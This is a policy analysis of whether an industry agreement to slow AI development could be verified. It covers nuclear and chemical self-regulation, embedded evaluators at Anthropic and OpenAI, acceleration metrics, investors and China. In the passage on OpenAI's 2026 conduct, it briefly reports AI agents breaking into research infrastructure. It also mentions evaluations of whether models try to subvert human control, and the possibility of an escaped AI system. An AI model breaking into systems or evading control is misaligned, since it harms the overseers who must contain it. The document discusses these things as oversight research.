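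## Would an agreement between AI developers hold?

Even a lawful agreement to slow down would last only as long as each developer believed the others were keeping to it. In the repeated games described earlier, the threat of retaliation sustains cooperation, but nobody can retaliate against cheating they can't see. The nuclear power and chemical industries both tried to police themselves after disasters, and nuclear power did it much better.

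### Two industries that policed themselves

The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979 frightened the public and threatened the future of every other nuclear plant in the United States. By the end of the year, the companies that ran those plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to raise one another's standards. Joseph Rees (1994) called his book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because one careless operator could ruin the others.

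INPO sends a team to each plant roughly every two years. The team includes experienced staff from other companies, who watch people work and examine how managers run the plant. INPO then grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5. It kept the grades from the public, but its president showed them to the industry's chief executives at a private annual meeting. An executive with a bad grade had to face a room full of people whose businesses depended on that plant's safety. The industry's mutual insurer required companies to belong to INPO and considered the grades when it set premiums, so bad grades also cost money.

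For years, INPO criticised the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, but its owner, the Philadelphia Electric Company, did not fix the problems. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president later told the company's board in a scathing letter that the company's recovery plan ignored the failings of its top managers. The company's two most senior executives soon left.

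Peer pressure helped change the leadership of a large company, which is more than most trade bodies could do. But INPO's private warnings had achieved little until the regulator closed the plant, and Rees argues that INPO's influence depended on the regulator's backing. INPO also had an advantage that AI developers lack. Most of its members were regional monopolies, so they lost no customers by helping one another.

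The chemical industry's programme, Responsible Care, had much weaker enforcement. American manufacturers adopted it in 1988, a few years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The main trade association required its members to accept codes on preventing pollution and accidents. At first, no outsider checked whether members followed the codes, and the association had no real penalty for members that didn't.

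Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) tested the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. They took the emissions that more than 3,000 chemical plants had reported to the government between 1987 and 1996, weighted them by toxicity, and compared each plant's total with the level expected for a plant of its size in the same line of business. Members improved no faster than non-members, and in some of the tests they appeared to improve more slowly. Companies that polluted more than their peers were also more likely to join, perhaps because they had more need to improve their reputations.

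King and Lenox could make this comparison only because the law required both members and non-members to report their emissions. No such public record exists for AI development. As with the nuclear companies, one AI developer's accident can hurt them all, but AI developers have no regulator that can reliably shut down a reckless member and no insurer that charges it more. An agreement among them would therefore start out closer to Responsible Care.

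### What would rivals have to see?

A developer could break an agreement to slow down without releasing anything, so rivals would need to know about three kinds of activity inside the company.

| Activity | How a developer could cheat | What an inspector would need to see |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | Train a more capable model than the agreement allows | Training records, and how the company uses its chips |
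| Research by AI systems | Let AI agents find better training methods, so that the same chips produce a stronger model | What the agents are working on, and how much computing power they use |
| Internal use of unreleased models | Keep its best model secret and use it to build the next one | Which models staff and agents use, and for what |

Large training runs are the easiest of these to detect, because they use huge numbers of chips for weeks. But the same chips can also run research agents or serve customers, so knowing that a data centre is busy isn't enough to tell whether it is training a model.

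OpenAI's conduct in the summer of 2026 shows why an inspector would need to see the whole company. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI越强，OpenAI和Anthropic为什么反而想踩刹车？* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI paused training for about two weeks on its newest model intended for release after agents broke into its research infrastructure in July. In August, early evidence suggested that another model, Astra, might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. OpenAI restricted Astra to a more secure environment, and the computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59% over the next week.

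Other models received 17% more computing power that week, which offset about 85% of the cut. These figures imply that total computing power fell by only about 2%. OpenAI was trying to contain one risky model and had not agreed to slow down overall, so it wasn't breaking a promise. But a rival that saw only the cut would have badly overestimated how much OpenAI had slowed.

Public models can also give a misleading picture of how fast AI is progressing. The think tank IFP notes that independent tests by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. But Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration at Anthropic becomes clear only when unreleased models are included.

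Testing a finished model just before release would also miss some dangers. The safety group Apollo Research points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

Technology might eventually do some of the checking. IFP wants government and industry to build a fully verifiable data centre and test hardware for monitoring AI. It also wants intelligence agencies to develop ways to monitor computing power without the other side's help. These are mostly proposals for research and prototypes, so an agreement made soon would have to rely on people inside the companies.

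### Evaluators with a desk and a badge

Amodei proposed embedded evaluators and called them the key step in verifying any promise to slow down. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

Anthropic has moved fairly quickly to bring in embedded evaluators. On 18 September, six days after his first essay, it announced that the consulting firm Accenture would evaluate its models and safeguards. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) estimates that each company will invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Anthropic is also paying Accenture, although *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company thinks pooled or government funding would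 be better.

In October Anthropic began giving employee-like access to METR, the non-profit evaluator. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio as an evaluator and says the company was talking to several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

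Since mid-August METR had been investigating how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team, equivalent to two and a half full-time staff, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. The team held about fifteen interviews with staff and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

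In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluator METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic could redact any confidential information. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic explained that the information could help other developers go faster. This concern is reasonable, but it is a difficult problem for any agreement to slow down, because the details that would prove a developer was keeping its promise could also help its rivals catch up.

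British MPs have run into the same problem. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic about the redactions in late November. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), who runs Anthropic's business in Britain and Ireland, refused to give the committee the missing information. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for the US Congress to issue a subpoena, which the company would find harder to refuse.

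Even so, METR has told the public things that Anthropic did not. In August Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same document, Anthropic called it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated from the private version that one important indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early warning threshold.

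The harshest critic of the arrangement is the blogger Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and it accepts free use of the companies' models, which is worth money. Anthropic can also tell METR's staff to leave, which a bank can't do to its supervisors because they work for the government.

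METR has been willing to contradict Anthropic, which suggests that friendship has not silenced it. In May METR (2026) also criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for not adequately supporting its conclusion. Gyges's last objection is harder to answer, because an evaluator that stays only by invitation is most likely to lose its access when it finds the company cheating. Its departure would warn rivals only if they had agreed beforehand to treat it as a warning.

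### OpenAI's narrower version

Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would also give outside evaluators employee-level access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced a pilot with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

At least two groups of outside evaluators have limited assignments. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people spending four months at OpenAI to find out whether its models try to subvert human control. They can look at training, testing and internal use, within agreed limits, and can tell the public what those limits are. Transluce staff will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

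NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the pilot fell far short of what OpenAI had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilot does not fulfil Altman's pledge, though it plausibly meets the looser terms of the White House accord. He still welcomes it because nobody forced OpenAI to act. These two assignments could reveal a dangerous model, but neither is meant to measure how fast OpenAI is developing its next model.

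Evaluators also depend on employees who feel free to talk to them. On 9 October OpenAI announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company accused them of breaking its rules on sensitive information, which all three dispute. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with the evaluator METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job.

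OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Outsiders can't tell who is right, and a company has to protect its secrets even from well-meaning people. But the three fear that what OpenAI said about the dismissals has discouraged open disagreement, and that could happen whoever is right. An employee who isn't sure what they're allowed to say may tell an evaluator nothing. OpenAI's rules for the November pilot include a procedure for talking to employees, which may help if staff trust it.

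METR now has agreements with both companies and could, in principle, tell each whether the other was keeping a promise without revealing how the other's models work. INPO's chief executives learned one another's grades in a similar way. METR would need broader access at OpenAI, and the arrangement would still raise the antitrust questions described earlier, but it is probably the most practical way for the two companies to check on each other soon.

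### How fast is too fast?

An evaluator can check a limit on the speed of AI progress only if the developers have agreed how to measure that speed. Anthropic uses AECI, its version of an Epoch AI index that combines scores on many tests. METR estimated that Anthropic's AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic, but was very unsure.

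These differences matter because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold that requires progress to be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI to be a plausible reason for the speedup. Anthropic told investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already met it. Developers that had agreed to slow down at a twofold speedup could argue for months about whether they had reached it, which would recreate the problem of the uncertain threshold from the laboratory experiments.

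The same acceleration can also look much larger if a company measures its researchers' output instead of its models' progress. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, explains the difference in three steps:

1. Models improve through both better methods and more computing power. To double overall progress through better methods alone, the methods have to improve two to three times as fast.
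2. Better methods require researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If both matter equally, improving methods three times as fast takes nine times as much labour.
3. New ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the figure to perhaps ten.

Cotra stresses that this figure is very uncertain, but it is close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff have informally reported. A company could therefore honestly describe the same situation as a doubling or a tenfold increase.

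OpenAI has published different measures. In *Research acceleration* (November 2026), it estimated that its agents completed 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. This measures how much work AI can do unaided, but not how much faster OpenAI's models are improving as a result. OpenAI has also released its models' perplexity (a measure of how well they predict text) over time, which Mowshowitz welcomed.

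Euronews' *Who decides when AI should slow down?* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are sharing data on how fast their models are improving but disagree on how to measure it and when to slow down. Amodei would have a developer stop if its model's capabilities outran its safeguards. OpenAI's chief scientist would base limits partly on perplexity, which measures the model but not its safeguards. A developer with a powerful model and excellent safeguards might therefore have to stop under OpenAI's proposal but not under Amodei's.

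InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026) reports that OpenAI published its own plan, with two safety principles for the whole industry, hours after Amodei's second essay. The companies are at least arguing about details, which they had little reason to do before they took a slowdown seriously. But each has a reason to prefer a measure that would stop its rival first.

### Pressure from investors

Investors could press a developer to leave an agreement even if its executives wanted to stay. In September, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) listed the profit motive among the main obstacles to a slowdown. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. OpenAI then said it would not sell shares to the public in 2026 while it continued its safety work, but Anthropic went ahead with its sale in November.

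Anthropic's share price now reflects what investors think of its caution, and its employees, many of whom own shares, can see that price every day. Anthropic has some protection as a public benefit corporation, because its directors must weigh its stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' financial interests. That makes a costly delay easier for them to defend than it would be for directors of an ordinary company. But the law doesn't require them to delay, and unhappy shareholders can still sell.

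Investors didn't seem to mind Anthropic's six-week training delay, but they might object to a year of slower growth, especially if a rival outside the agreement were taking Anthropic's customers.

A stock market listing could also make cheating harder. A company that sells shares to the public has to warn investors about serious risks, and it can be sued if it misleads them. Anthropic warned in its listing documents that it might soon meet its threshold for dramatic acceleration. OpenAI has no comparable duty to the public until it lists its own shares, so for now investors can learn more about Anthropic, the more cautious company.

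### China, open models and Meta

An agreement between the leading American developers would leave out their Chinese rivals. Amodei considers it reckless to build AI too fast, but believes that if democracies don't build it at all, authoritarian governments will. Partly for this reason, he called a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable" in his second essay. He wants the United States to work with China on safety while keeping its restrictions on exports of advanced chips.

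These aims conflict to some extent. Export controls help American developers stay ahead, which makes it safer for them to slow down. But the controls also give China a reason to suspect that Americans talk about safety to keep China behind. Checking compliance would be even harder. If Anthropic won't show its research data to a British parliamentary committee, it is unlikely to show the data to Chinese inspectors.

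The US and Chinese governments took a first step in September 2026, when the White House announced an incident reporting hotline with China during a Chinese state visit. Amodei welcomed the hotline, which might stop one country from mistaking an escaped AI system for a deliberate attack. However, this is an easy form of cooperation, since neither country has to slow down or let the other check anything.

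Some American policy groups want the talks to go further. In *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the Center for American Progress urged the two governments to define their most urgent safety concerns and share research. IFP wants the governments to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and prepare ways to verify compliance.

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. The best ones are Chinese and some months behind the best American models. A developer can't take back an open-weight model after publishing it, and no embedded evaluator can monitor how people use it. An agreement could cover the developer's next model but not the copies already in circulation.

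Meta is the most important American company outside the core group. It signed the White House accord and has worked with METR on a pilot risk assessment, but it isn't one of the three companies planning a standards body, and its chief executive opposed new government rules. An American law would restrain Meta, while export controls and talks with China would not. This is another reason for developers that want a slowdown to prefer legislation to a private pact.

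### How much time could a partial agreement buy?

Supporters of a partial agreement can reply that it doesn't have to include everyone. If its members are far enough ahead, they can slow down and still be in front when they speed up again. How long they can slow down depends on the size of their lead and how fast the best outsider is moving.

Suppose the members of an agreement are six months ahead of an outsider and slow to half their usual speed. If the outsider moves at the members' old speed, it catches up after 12 months. The members make six months of normal progress in that time, so safety researchers gain six months. If the members stopped completely, the outsider would catch up in six months, and researchers would still gain six. The time gained equals the lead if the outsider moves at the members' old speed, however sharply the members slow down.

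| Outsider's speed, compared with the members' usual speed | Outsider catches up after | Extra time for safety research |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 24 months | 12 months |
| 100% | 12 months | 6 months |
| 125% | 8 months | 4 months |

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why outsiders' speed matters so much. Developers that learn by copying the leaders' models will probably slow down somewhat when the leaders do, because they will have less to copy. IFP recommends tighter export controls and action against copying to give the United States more time to manage the risks. But outsiders that use AI to speed up their research could catch up sooner than their past progress suggests.

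Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two for safety research. A six-month lead over China would not be enough for that unless Chinese developers also slowed down. The agreement would provide even less time if a leading American developer stayed out, since the top American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The members could limit their risk by agreeing to speed up again if an outsider came within, say, two months of them. Joining would then be much less dangerous, and each member would have less reason to cheat out of fear. But they could not use the last two months of their lead for safety research. They would also need to know how close the outsider was, which could be difficult because a Chinese developer can hide its best model as easily as an American one can.
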